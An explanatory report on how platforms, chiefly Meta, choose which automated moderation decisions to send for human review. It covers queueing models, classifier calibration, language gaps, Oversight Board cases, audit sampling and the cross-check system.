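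Someone reading the Wikipedia comments in random order would have to read about 92,590 of them. The next table shows the average total after people had labelled about 8,000 items, for each way the researchers chose those items.

| Items chosen for labelling | Wikipedia | ASKfm |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 47,106 | 42,385 |
| Most likely to be abusive | 25,950 | 30,709 |
| Model least certain | 21,144 | 30,442 |

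Training on the least certain items cut the cost by 55% on Wikipedia and 28% on ASKfm, compared with training on randomly chosen items. After only 202 labels, however, it mostly did worse than random selection. For some of the rarest types of abuse, the total cost began to rise again after about 45 batches of 100, because further training no longer improved the ranking enough to offset the cost of the extra labels.

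Uncertainty was a bad guide in the spam example but is a good one here because the reviews serve a different purpose. Labelling an uncertain comment improves the ranking of all the comments that nobody has read yet, a benefit that the review-value formula leaves out. The cost model assumes that every violation is equally harmful, every review takes the same amount of time, and every label is correct.

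The experiments also used fixed collections, whereas posts arrive continuously. The method would suit a search through old decisions, such as finding the hostage videos that Meta removed before it changed its rule in November 2023.

### Why one more case slows down the others

The formula treats each case separately, but adding a case to a queue can delay others, and mistakes in the delayed cases then do harm for longer. When a platform decides whether to add a case, D should include that extra harm.

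Lykouris and Weng model this problem. Posts of different types arrive over time, and software immediately keeps or removes each one and decides whether to queue it for review. Each post has a lifetime during which people would see it. A mistake does harm throughout that lifetime unless a reviewer corrects it.

Suppose one post arrives every minute, reviewers finish one every two minutes on average, and people stop looking at a post after 100 minutes. If the software never asks for help, the reviewers sit idle. If it sends them everything in order of arrival, about 50 posts are waiting after 100 minutes, and a new arrival will wait another 100 minutes, by which time nobody is looking at it. From then on, the reviewers' work achieves almost nothing. Fixed thresholds can cause similar problems, because too many posts may fall between them at busy times and too few at quiet times.

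Lykouris and Weng's rule, BACID, estimates the harm a review could prevent by multiplying the expected harm per minute from leaving the software's decision in place by the post's lifetime. It scales this figure down and adds the post to the review queue only if the result is at least as large as the number of posts of the same type already there.

For example, in a system with four types of post and a lifetime of 100 minutes for each, the scaling factor is 1/√(4 × 100), or 0.05. For one type, the software is wrong half the time and each mistake does harm of 1 a minute, so the expected harm is 0.5 a minute. The scaled saving is 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5, and BACID admits posts of this type while no more than two are waiting. For another type, the software is wrong only 10% of the time but each mistake does harm of 20 a minute, so the expected harm is 2 a minute. The scaled saving is 10, and BACID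 admits posts of this type while no more than ten are waiting. Two fixed thresholds on the score would have favoured the type with the 50% error rate.

Lykouris and Weng measure each policy by its regret, the extra harm per period compared with an idealised schedule that has the same reviewers. In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to the longest lifetime of a post if the platform uses only software or sends everything to people. Under BACID, it grows with the square root of that lifetime, so if posts stay in circulation four times as long, the upper limit on its regret doubles instead of quadrupling. They also prove that no fixed, non-random policy can avoid square-root growth in every case. In their simulations, BACID beat rules that ignored the queue, but the arrival rates were invented, so its benefit on a real platform is unknown.

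*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to language models backed by human experts. It calculates the total waiting time involved in clearing a queue when no new cases arrive. If experts finish one case every two minutes on average, adding a case to an empty queue creates two minutes of waiting, while adding one to a queue of 20 creates 42 minutes. The best policy therefore raises the threshold for escalation as the backlog grows. In tests on mathematics and medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made a large difference when experts were slow and none when they could answer each case before the next arrived.

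*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook, now Meta, used to study its review queues. The simulator replays past review jobs with their real arrival times, outcomes and view counts over time, along with reviewers' schedules and skills. Managers can see what might happen if they hired more people or moved work between offices.

In one example, reviewers in Texas would take on a queue that teams in India and the Philippines had been handling. The Texas team's work would rise from 1,601 hours to 1,653, out of 1,660 available, so the reviewers would be busy 99.6% of the time instead of 96.4%. The average time to a decision would go from 189 seconds to 1,343, or more than 22 minutes. The added work is a small share of the total, but it would use up 52 of the team's 59 spare hours. With so little spare time, the team would take much longer to clear a backlog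 after a busy spell.

Facebook used a simulator because its queues did not meet the assumptions of standard queueing theory. Under the well-known cµ rule, a manager serves first the job for which a minute of work prevents the most harm from delay. The usual proofs assume that arrivals are steady, that there are enough staff, and that the harm from delaying a job is known when it arrives. Facebook's arrivals fluctuated, it had too few reviewers for the work, and it learned how severe a violation was only when somebody reviewed it.

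QUEST also measures review value, which Makhijani and colleagues describe as the bad experiences a review prevents relative to its cost. They used it to compare two ways of dividing reviewers among three groups of queues, A, B and C. Most of the valuable jobs were in A and C. One plan ranked the groups strictly in the order A, B, C, and the other put 60% of the work into A and C together and 40% into B. Strict ranking did better when reviewers were scarce, because they spent most of their time on A. The split did better with more reviewers, because strict ranking sent them to B before C.

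Another simulation gave extra weight to posts about civic matters, health and COVID-19. Multiplying their priority by four achieved at least half of the possible increase in reviews of those topics, while overall coverage of widely viewed posts fell only modestly. A platform can therefore favour topics of public interest without neglecting other posts. Although the weights made reviewers more likely to see a civic post, their purpose was to catch harmful posts before many people saw them. The published charts do not show the actual quantities, so outsiders cannot tell how large these effects were.

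### How Meta ranked its queue

By December 2021, about 15,000 people were reviewing more than two million posts a day for Meta, or roughly 130 each. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022) explain in *Bandits for Online Calibration* how the company put those posts in order. It gave each one an "integrity value":

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The constant keeps severe violations from ranking too low when few people are likely to view them. If the constant were 1,000, for example, a post with a severity of 10 and 100 expected views would score 11,000, ahead of a post with a severity of 1 and 9,000 expected views, which would score 10,000.

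Meta does not know how severe a post is until someone reviews it, so it has to predict severity from many classifiers and hand-written rules whose scores are not directly comparable. It rescales each classifier's score to match how severe posts with similar scores turned out to be when people reviewed them, then takes the highest result. It updates the scales every five minutes and gives recent reviews more weight, because people who break Meta's rules keep changing how they do it.

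This is a bandit method, named after a gambler who must try several slot machines to find out which one pays best. The system gets the true outcome only for posts it sends to reviewers. It therefore adds a bonus to scores backed by little evidence, so that reviewers check some of those posts and their decisions show whether the scores are reliable. It then uses an adapted version of the cµ rule that puts first the posts whose integrity value is changing fastest.

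From 9 to 20 August 2021, Meta compared the method with its previous system, which used a single model for all types of violation. Reviewers handled 963,908 jobs under the new method and 1,184,526 under the old one. Integrity value rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%) with the same number of reviewers. Meta calculated that the old system would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year to match that gain. This is equivalent to about 390 full-time reviewers working 2,000 hours a year each.

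The test provides little evidence about emergencies. Meta removed the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets from it partway through because of world events, and the Taliban captured Kabul on 15 August. Violations, views and errors were probably changing fastest in those markets.

A larger limitation is that a review scores nothing when it leaves a permitted post up. The three factors Meta names for its queue share this limitation. Posts that software had already removed by itself, as it later did with the hospital video, never entered this ranking. To find wrongful removals, Meta would have had to add removed posts to the pool of cases and assign a value to correcting mistakes.

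Lykouris and Weng raise a different objection, that this kind of method chooses reviews for their immediate benefit and can neglect their value in improving the software's decisions about later posts. In their example, text posts are harmful half the time and videos 95% of the time, but the software starts with information only about text. Text posts stay in circulation 96 times as long as videos and always have the longer queue. With high probability, reviewers never see a video, so the software gets no evidence that videos are harmful and leaves them all up. Lykouris and Weng propose reserving one place in the queue for a post of a type the software still has too little information about, and reviewing that post first.

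Saketos and colleagues deal with the same problem by using a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy. Until experts have checked enough answers at a given level of confidence, the system assumes the lowest accuracy that fits the evidence. Otherwise, a lucky run of correct answers could cause the system to stop escalating such cases, and it would get no further evidence to correct the mistake.

### What if the reviewer is wrong?

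Most of this research assumes that reviewers are always right. Lykouris and Weng's reviewers see exactly how harmful a post is, and Saketos and colleagues' experts always know the answer. Bachar and colleagues count every error that reaches a reviewer as caught. The next table shows how this assumption affects the first example by comparing reviewers who never make mistakes with the ones described earlier.

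| | Value per minute if reviewers never err | Value per minute with c = 0.85, f = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| War footage | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Celebrity posts | 0.60 | −1.45 |
| Spam | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The celebrity posts come second in the queue, ahead of spam, if reviewers are perfect, but with realistic reviewers the platform would do better not to review the posts at all. A model that assumes reviewers are perfect and delay does no harm can never produce this result, because under those assumptions a review never makes things worse.

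Using the same c and f for every case is also unrealistic, since the slang or missing context that confuses a classifier may confuse a person too. If reviewers corrected only 40% of wrongful removals of war footage and reversed 50% of the correct ones, their reviews would prevent as much harm as they caused. A platform should therefore measure both rates separately for each group of decisions it plans to review.

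Another problem with Meta's bandit method is that it learns from reviewers' decisions, and Meta uses those same decisions to measure its success. If reviewers keep mistaking documentation of war crimes for banned graphic violence, the system learns to send them more of this documentation, and each mistaken removal raises the integrity value. The 13% gain may include such removals, which the experiment could not detect.

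Some posts may have no agreed right answer for a reviewer to find. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave 1,000 comments from a hate-speech dataset to five copies of a language model, each with different instructions, such as to prevent harm or to protect free expression. They compared the copies' written reasons as well as their decisions to try to predict which comments had divided human annotators. They were most interested in cases where the copies gave similar reasons but reached opposite conclusions, which might point to a conflict of values.

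Combining reasons and decisions worked somewhat better than using the split in votes alone. Given one comment that had strongly divided people and one that had not, the combined method ranked the divisive one higher about 72% of the time, compared with 66% for the vote split. Wawer and Chudziak caution that people may also disagree because context is missing, the policy is unclear or somebody was careless.

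More context or a careful second look can settle those kinds of disagreement. If informed reviewers still disagree about what the rule should protect, c and f only measure how often a reviewer agrees with whoever has the final say. Another reviewer would only add another opinion, so the people who write the rule need to decide what it means.

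## How can a platform tell where its machines are likely to be wrong?

To rank decisions for review, a platform needs to estimate p, the chance that the software got a particular post wrong. It can't measure p directly, because nobody knows the right answer until someone has judged the post. It has to rely on evidence such as the classifier's score, disagreement between models, the results of appeals, and past mistakes on certain subjects or in certain languages. Each kind of evidence misses some errors.

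### What a score of 0.95 means

A classifier's scores show how likely it is to be wrong only if it is calibrated, meaning that each score matches the share of posts with that score that break the rule. For example, about 95% of the posts that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.95 break the rule, so removing one of them has about a 5% chance of being a mistake. A platform can check calibration by having people judge a batch of posts and comparing their judgments with the scores.

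| Score | Posts | Posts that broke the rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 150 (75%) | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 165 (55%) | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 500 | 50 (10%) | 0 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average of the gaps, weighted by the number of posts in each group. Here it is only 0.085, even though one in four of the platform's most confident removals is wrong and the platform expected one in 20. If it used the scores to estimate p, it would underestimate by a factor of five the harm that reviewing those removals prevents.

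Language models tend to be overconfident. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open-weight models on about 1,400 English items, about half of them harmful, from seven safety tests, and found that all six were overconfident. A correction called temperature scaling, which pulls all of a model's probabilities towards 50%, cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

But the correction does not change the order of the items, so it can't help a platform that sends its least confident decisions to people. That approach works only if most wrong answers rank near the bottom for confidence. The next table shows what happened when Hu set aside the half of the items each model was least confident about, as if for human review.

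| Model | Calibration error before correction | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 14% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 17% | 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 32% | 25% |

Qwen and OLMo were almost equally well calibrated, but setting aside half the items cut Qwen's error rate by about two-thirds and OLMo's by less than a quarter. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that models with similar calibration can differ this much in how far their error rates fall.

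A score that is too unreliable for removing posts can still be useful for ranking them. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score, so reviewers could find that half by starting there. But many of the highest-scoring tweets were not hateful. In every language studied, fully automated moderation would have removed a lot of permitted posts or missed a lot of hate.

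### When the mix of posts changes

A classifier can do well in a test and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags in use. Suppose it catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of permitted posts. In a test with 1,000 of each, it flags 950 posts, about 95% of them correctly. If only 1% of posts on the platform break the rule, then among 10,000 posts it flags 90 of the 100 violations and 495 of the 9,900 permitted posts, so about 85% of its flags are wrong.

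*SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial safety detector in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), warns of this base-rate problem. The vendor's documentation, which covers a different version of the model, doesn't include a figure for how often the detector flags harmless text.

A news event can have a similar effect on a classifier that was well calibrated the week before. Suppose 1,000 posts a week score about 0.9 for graphic violence, and 900 of them break the rule. Then a war starts. Violations at that score double, but witnesses and journalists post 12 times as much permitted footage that also scores about 0.9. There are now 1,800 violations and 1,200 permitted posts, so a post that scores 0.9 has a 60% chance of breaking the rule.

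A score can also understate the chance of a violation. Meta reports that real-world events raised the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook from 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. If violating posts became that much more common but otherwise looked the same, a score that used to mean a 50% chance of a violation would now mean about 57%.

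A platform can't know which way its scores have shifted until people label some of the new posts. When Meta lowered its thresholds in October 2023, it was relying on scores whose meaning the war may have changed.

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, measured how much calibration varies with the material. A cheap commercial model scored 142,658 public comments, and Yadav compared each score with the share of people who had called the comment toxic. The calibration error was 0.25 on the whole set, which Yadav had weighted towards disputed comments, and 0.33 on an ordinary random sample. It was 0.29 on hate-speech data from another platform. Correcting the scores reduced the error on the random sample to 0.13, which is still large.

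Not all of the more expensive models were better calibrated than the cheap one. Yadav tested 14 of them on 56 comments, and their calibration error ranged from 0.05 for GPT-5.6-sol to 0.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.16 for the cheap model. The sample is too small to rank the models reliably.

### Disagreement and second opinions

A model can be very confident about a comment that divides people. In Yadav's test, the model gave scores of about 0.97 to comments that only 49% of people, on average, had called toxic. One sarcastic comment about the victims of a mass killing scored 0.96, although only 30% had called it toxic. If a platform sent only low-confidence cases to reviewers, they would never see that comment.

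Yadav got a better signal by asking the model six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was insulting, threatening or obscene, and measuring how uncertain the answers were. When one of the most disputed comments was paired with one of the others, this method ranked the disputed one higher 75% of the time, compared with 46% for the model's ordinary confidence. On the hate-speech data from the other platform, the figure was 52%, barely better than chance. Questions that capture why people disagree about one kind of content may not suit another.

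Disputed comments are also not always the best use of a reviewer's time. In Yadav's main test of weighted outcomes, a wrongful removal carried a penalty of 1, a missed violation 5, and a review 0.5. If half of people call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected penalty of 0.5, the same as a review, so sending it to a reviewer saves nothing.

Ordinary confidence was the better guide to harmful mistakes in this test, but partly by luck. A raw score of 0.5 happened to correspond to a true share of about 0.24, close to the 0.17 at which removing a comment became less harmful than leaving it up. A platform with well-calibrated scores would do better to calculate the expected harm directly.

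A platform can also find doubtful cases by running a comment through several models, or several copies of one model, and checking whether their answers match. In Wawer and Chudziak's test, the vote split among five copies picked out the more divisive of two comments 66% of the time, compared with 64% for the consistency of ten repeated answers and 61% for a single copy's stated confidence. But copies of one model have the same gaps in knowledge, so they may all give the same wrong answer when a comment contains slang they can't interpret.

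When two models share mistakes, reviewing only the posts they disagree on can miss many errors. Suppose each model misjudges 100 of 1,000 posts. If their mistakes are independent, they make about 10 of the same ones and disagree on 180 posts. Reviewing those posts would catch 90 of the first model's 100 mistakes. If they share 80 mistakes, they disagree on only 40 posts, which would make them look more trustworthy, but reviewing those posts would catch only 20 of the first model's mistakes.

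Having a language model check a classifier's decision is more promising because the two work differently. The language model can read the caption and the policy, so it may detect that someone posted a violent video to condemn the violence. The benefit shrinks if both learned from the same reviewers' past decisions, since they may have learned the same mistakes.

Some second opinions depend on details that should not matter. Hu tested four models on three sets of items and swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag". In four of the 12 combinations of model and item set, the model switched from flagging too much to flagging too little, or the reverse. Asking a model to explain its reasoning first may not help, because in Bachar and colleagues' experiments this made models more confident without improving their calibration.

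### Known weak spots

Even when no score reveals an error, a platform can look for the kinds of post it knows its software misjudges. Satire and condemnation often repeat the words or images that a rule forbids, so the software can wrongly remove them with high confidence. It can also miss coded language that breaks the rules, because the post contains little that a classifier would recognise as banned.

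In one Oversight Board case, a Facebook post in Polish showed a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag. The text referred to curtains that hang themselves and to "spring cleaning", and the user's profile said they were transphobic. Together, these details made the post a call for transgender people to kill themselves, but Meta's software didn't detect this meaning, and the company left the post up until the Board intervened. A reviewer who saw only the picture might have missed it too.

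A model may also be weak on a category of rules. The four moderation models Hu tested raised fewer false alarms on average than the general-purpose models. But one of them, Google's ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed about half of the harmful items. A platform therefore needs error rates for each of its own rules, because a good overall result may come from rules the model already covers.

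Some of the largest known gaps in accuracy are between languages. The digital rights group EFF says that documents leaked by Frances Haugen showed that Meta's terrorism detectors wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the Arabic posts they deleted were nonviolent, not that they deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts.

EFF also cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found that labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili contained errors and bias, partly because companies hired too few speakers of those languages. Bad labels make a classifier's mistakes harder to detect, because its output can match the labels perfectly and still be wrong.

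A long list of supported languages is weak evidence that a model works well in all of them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two moderation models that are said to cover 17 and 119 languages, but much of their multilingual training data was machine-translated from English examples. Such data is unlikely to include much local slang. The paper also cites a 28-language test in which language models had trouble recognising harm that depended on context, such as subtle insults.

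Models can also be more overconfident in some languages than in others. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning on well-resourced languages could make models much more confident in languages with little data, with little or no gain in accuracy. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 11% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong in English, compared with 18% in Mandarin. Neither study tested moderation, but if moderation models have the same problem, a single confidence threshold would send too few cases from some languages to people.

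In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found that when small models passed their least confident answers to larger ones, the share passed on differed by up to 30 percentage points among English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Setting the same share for every language removed the gap with little loss of overall accuracy. A moderation platform should probably go further and send reviewers more cases from the languages where it has found more errors.

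Confidence was also much more useful for some tasks than others. When Hossen and colleagues asked the models to classify a text by topic, low confidence was a fairly good sign that the larger model would correct a mistake, but on questions that tested knowledge and reasoning, it was no better than chance. Deciding whether a local nickname refers to a banned group may be more like answering those questions than classifying by topic.

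A system trained to predict a model's mistakes can do badly on new material. Bachar and colleagues tested one such system, a router, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The router ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 88% of the time on English texts but only 68% of the time on videos in 12 languages. The model's own probabilities did better on the videos, at 75%. Both the medium and the languages changed, so it is unclear which caused the router's drop.

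### The Colombian cartoon

A successful appeal is stronger evidence of an error than any score, because someone has looked at the post again and changed the decision. If many people win appeals about the same image, the platform also needs to fix whatever keeps removing it.

One example is the Colombian police cartoon, which a user posted during protests over a police killing. The crest in the cartoon included the words "Bolillo y Pata", or "Baton and Kick". The cartoon broke no rule, but a reviewer mistakenly added it to a matching bank for criminal organisations. When Meta's software removed this user's copy in January 2022, it had three views and no user reports.

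The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that two reviewers normally had to agree before an image was added to this type of bank. If two reviewers approved adding the cartoon, both made the same mistake. The user appealed, but Meta kept the post down under a different rule, against inciting violence. Of the 215 people who appealed removals of the cartoon, this user was apparently one of only five who lost.

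Meta had a system for detecting bank entries with many successful appeals, and it alerted the engineering team around the time of the removal. But when the Board raised the case a month later, nobody had reviewed the entry, and it was unclear whether the engineers had told the people responsible for reviewing it. Meta took the cartoon out of the bank and reversed the remaining removals and penalties only after that.

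Meta could have suspected a mistake well before it had received 215 appeals. EU users win about 30% of their appeals to platforms. If that were the normal rate for an image in a bank, five wins in a row would happen by chance only about once in 400 times. A rule that triggered a new check after five straight wins would very probably have caught the cartoon early, and the check would have taken only a few minutes. The rule would not help with images whose users seldom appeal, so a platform also needs to check images that cause many removals but draw few appeals.

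Meta did not let the Board publish how many removals the cartoon caused, but a hypothetical example shows how much checking a bank entry can achieve. Suppose one bank entry in 50 is wrong and leads to 2,000 wrongful removals. Careful reviewers could prevent all 2,000 by checking 50 entries. If they checked individual removals instead, and 9% were wrong, they would have to review about 22,000 to find as many mistakes.

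Checking a bank entry deserves more care than checking one post, because wrongly removing a correct entry could let through every later copy. At the time, Meta audited individual banks but had no overall measure of their accuracy for each policy, so it couldn't tell whether matching was less accurate for criminal organisations than for, say, child abuse images.

### The breast cancer posts

In 2020, Meta's software removed as nudity a picture posted for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. Five of the picture's eight photographs showed uncovered nipples, but Facebook's rules, which also applied to Instagram, expressly allowed these in posts about breast cancer.

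The user appealed, but according to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the company learned of the error only when the Board took up the case. The company restored the post in December, after the campaign had ended.

The classifier had correctly detected nudity, but nothing in the system applied the exception, so better calibration of the nudity score would not have prevented the mistake.

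In July 2021 Meta introduced better detection of text on images and a new classifier for health content. When these indicated that a post might be about breast cancer, the system could send it to a person instead of removing it. This contributed to the 2,500 extra reviews that Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) dates to between 25 February and 27 March 2023. The software only had to recognise a reason to doubt the first classifier, which is much easier than deciding whether the exception applied.

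At one minute a post, 2,500 reviews would take about 42 hours, or roughly one person's working week. If reviewers left up half of the posts, one improvement to how the system handled an exception would have prevented 1,250 wrongful removals in a month.

Meta's count for a slightly later period was lower, at 1,000 posts between 21 March and 18 April. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) gives this figure without explaining the drop. The decision also covers 15 more posts that Meta wrongly removed in late 2024. Six had drawings of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four included photographs with captions about someone's experience of the disease. Better detection of words on an image would not necessarily help when the context comes from a caption or a scar. A platform should therefore keep testing a weak spot after fixing the errors it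 knows about.

### What a review queue can't measure

In 2021 the Oversight Board asked Meta to continuously audit a representative sample of its automated removals. By 2025, the Board considered that Meta had not addressed the request. Better targeting of reviews can't replace such a sample, because reviewers label only the posts they receive. This is known as the selective labels problem. If a classifier gives a coded threat a score of 0.02 and nobody reports the post, no reviewer will see it and the platform will have no evidence that the score was wrong.

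Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts and sends 2,000 uncertain ones to a review queue. Reviewers find that the software's best guess was wrong for 800 of them, or 40%. The software is also wrong about 640 of the other 98,000 posts, or about 0.65%. The error rate in the queue is therefore much higher than the overall rate of 1.44%, and the queue contains none of those 640 mistakes.

The table compares two ways of auditing 1,000 of the 98,000 posts. A simple random audit gives every post the same chance of selection. A stratified audit divides the posts into groups and takes more posts from groups where errors are common or important. The table shows how many mistakes each audit would find on average, rounded.

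| Software's decision | Posts | Mistakes | Random audit | Stratified audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 3,000 | 300 | 3 in 31 | 40 in 400 |
| Left up, middling score | 5,000 | 250 | 3 in 51 | 15 in 300 |
| Left up, low score | 90,000 | 90 | 1 in 918 | 0 in 300 |

With the random audit, the platform could say only that between about 2% and 26% of removals were wrong. The stratified audit narrows the range to 7% to 13%. To estimate the total number of mistakes, the platform scales each group's result up to the group's full size, so 40 mistakes in 400 removals become 300 in 3,000.

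The stratified audit is least reliable for posts with low scores. If reviewers happened to find one missed violation among the 300 low-scoring posts they checked, the estimate for the whole group would be 300, more than three times the true number. To find ten, they would have to check about 10,000 posts.

Auditing 1,000 posts takes about 33 hours if two people each spend a minute on every post. One person could review the whole queue of 2,000 in the same time. That is a heavy burden for a small platform, but larger platforms don't need a larger sample. Auditing 1,000 posts gives almost the same precision for a platform with 100 million posts as for one with 100,000.

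Meta audits removals on a large scale. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of the content the company has acted on. Two people may check the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Because the sample includes only content that Meta acted on, it can't reveal violations that Meta missed.

To estimate the number of wrongful removals, Meta calculates precision separately for each type of violation. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains why by contrasting spam, which accounts for hundreds of millions of actions a quarter on Facebook, with violence and incitement, which accounts for fewer than 10 million. If Meta made 300 million spam removals, 95% of them correct, and 8 million removals for violence and incitement, 70% of them correct, overall precision would be about 94%. Applying that average to violence and incitement would give an estimate of about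 450,000 wrongful removals, when the true number was 2.4 million.

Averages over time can also hide errors. Meta reports that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a "very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. If they had doubled for three days, the total for the quarter would have risen by only about 3%. To catch such faults, or a sudden change in calibration after an attack, a platform needs to take small samples every day. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, critics inside Meta say the company lacks adequate measures of how well its new models perform. Meta rejects the criticism.

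A company of Meta's size could afford a separate audit for each language. If two labellers checked each post, reviewing 400 removals for every combination of 20 rules and 50 languages would take about 13,000 hours, or roughly seven people working for a year. Finding people who know each language well enough would probably be harder. Some combinations would also have too few removals to sample. When a group has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next broader group, so its estimate for a small group may miss an unusually high error rate.

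## How should public interest count, and what did Meta's second-review system show?

To decide which cases people should review first, a platform has to judge both how often its software errs and how much the public would lose if it removed a particular post by mistake. Meta's cross-check system, which gives some posts a further human check before the company acts on them, is the best-documented attempt to do both. The evidence comes from a whistleblower, Meta and an inquiry by the Oversight Board, and it covers only one company.

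Cross-check, Meta's second-review system, has two paths. The first covers a list of accounts, pages and groups that Meta keeps. When Meta's software or a reviewer decides that one of them has broken a rule, the company normally waits for further reviewers before acting. The second path can apply to any user. A program called the cross-check ranker scores posts that Meta is about to act on and queues the highest-scoring ones for a second review.

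The Board found in 2022 that, on both paths, the post stayed fully visible while it waited for review. If any reviewer decided that it broke no rule, the process ended and the post stayed up.

### From a list to a ranked queue

Facebook started the system in 2013. According to Facebook's *Policy Advisory Opinion Request* (2021), staff listed accounts where a mistake seemed especially risky, such as those of politicians, journalists, human rights organisations and important business partners. Until September 2020, most employees could add an account to the list. Reviewers took flagged posts in order of arrival until 2020, when the company began ranking most of them by the sensitivity of the account and the severity of both the alleged violation and the penalty.

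Some listed users also got a privilege unrelated to preventing mistakes. Facebook warned them that it had flagged a post and gave them 12 to 48 hours to delete it without receiving a strike. Facebook ended this practice in May 2021 because of concerns about fairness and legitimacy.

The Oversight Board learned of cross-check that year, when it asked whether Meta had treated Donald Trump's account differently from others. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee, and reported that cross-check exempted influential users from normal moderation. Meta then asked the Board for advice. The Board sent Meta 74 questions, and the company fully answered 58.

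By then Meta had begun to add the ranked path, called General Secondary Review, which it extended to all users in early 2022. The path for listed accounts was called Early Response Secondary Review until April 2024 and is now Sensitive Entity Secondary Review. Meta counted about 550,000 listed users and entities on 1 October 2021, and its *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* gives about 660,000 for 16 October. The whole system handled several thousand cases a day, most of them ranked posts.

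### What the ranker looks for

The ranker uses five factors:

- **Topic sensitivity:** how controversial the subject is, or how much attention it is getting.
- **Severity of the penalty:** what Meta is about to do to the post or account.
- **Likelihood of wrongful removal:** how probable it is that the first decision was a mistake.
- **Predicted reach:** how many people would probably see the post.
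- **Account sensitivity:** a rating of whoever posted it, based largely on the lists.

Unlike Meta's main review queue, the ranker factors in the harm that taking a post down could do, so a video of police beating a protester could move up in its ranking because the topic is sensitive. Meta gives live video of police violence as an example of a post that might lead it to add the person who shared it to a list.

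In the review-value formula, the third factor estimates p and the other four are a rough guide to harm, but much of that harm was to Meta. The Board found that topic and account sensitivity carried the most weight, and that account sensitivity partly reflected how far up the company a complaint would go. Meta rated an account's sensitivity as extremely high if a mistake might be escalated to the chief executive or chief operating officer.

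Facebook based the ranker on interviews with 14 of its own staff, and nobody outside the company, about which mistakes were riskiest. Facebook reports that the staff worried most about mistakes that could make the company look as if it were deliberately suppressing speech, particularly on politics and social justice. Mistakes that embarrass the company often hurt the public too, but a wrongful removal can hurt the public without embarrassing the company when the person who loses the post has no way to draw attention to the mistake.

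### The figures from 2022

The next table compares the two paths, using the figures Meta gave the Board.

| | Listed accounts | Ranked posts |
|---|---|---|
| Second review | Guaranteed | Only if reviewers have time |
| Overturn rate | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 80% in February 2022, about 70% from March to May |
| Waiting time | More than five days on average, 222 at the longest | Two to four days before a post times out |
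| If nobody reviews the post | It stays up | Meta applies the original penalty |

For listed accounts, decisions took an average of about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 days for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. Meta's target for the first extra review was 12 to 120 hours, depending on how severe the violation might be.

The same regional teams served both paths and had to deal with listed accounts first, so ranked posts got only the time that remained. If 1,000 ranked posts timed out and reviewers would have overturned 70% of the decisions, Meta would have penalised 700 posts that reviewers would have cleared, even though its own software had flagged them as possible mistakes. The true share was probably lower, because posts that timed out tended to rank below those that reviewers reached, but the Board still thought it highly likely that Meta was wrongly removing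 many posts this way.

Meta told the Board it wanted a high overturn rate, because a low one would mean it was checking the wrong content. By that standard, reviewing ranked posts was the more reliable use of reviewers' time, but Meta guaranteed review to listed accounts.

The list also favoured rich countries. People in the United States and Canada made up 9% of Facebook's monthly users, but 42% of the posts reviewed through the list came from there. Meta's average revenue per person in those two countries was about three times as high as in Europe and 12 times as high as in the Asia-Pacific region. The Board thought this financial incentive partly explained the imbalance.

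### What a high overturn rate proves

The 75% overturn rate is far above the error rate for Facebook removals, which was about 9% by Meta's 2026 figures. The ranker selects doubtful decisions by design, so the 75% rate can't be applied to all of Meta's removals. The two figures also come from different years and may cover different mixes of posts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that software can find some of the clusters of error.

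The overturn rate can't show that the second reviewer was right. Suppose careful reviewers receive 1,000 posts, 740 of them permitted. They clear 703 of the permitted posts and mistakenly clear 13 of the 260 violations. Lenient reviewers receive another 1,000 posts, 600 of them permitted, and clear 594 of those along with 120 violations. Both groups overturn about 71% of the decisions, but the lenient reviewers leave up nine times as many violations. Meta would have needed a separate check of the final decisions to tell the two apart. The Board saw no evidence that the company measured whether cross-check was more accurate than its ordinary process.

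First reviewers may have followed their instructions correctly in some decisions that were later overturned. Posts from listed accounts went to specialists who could restore them under exceptions that ordinary reviewers could not apply. In such cases, the fault lies in who is allowed to apply the exception.

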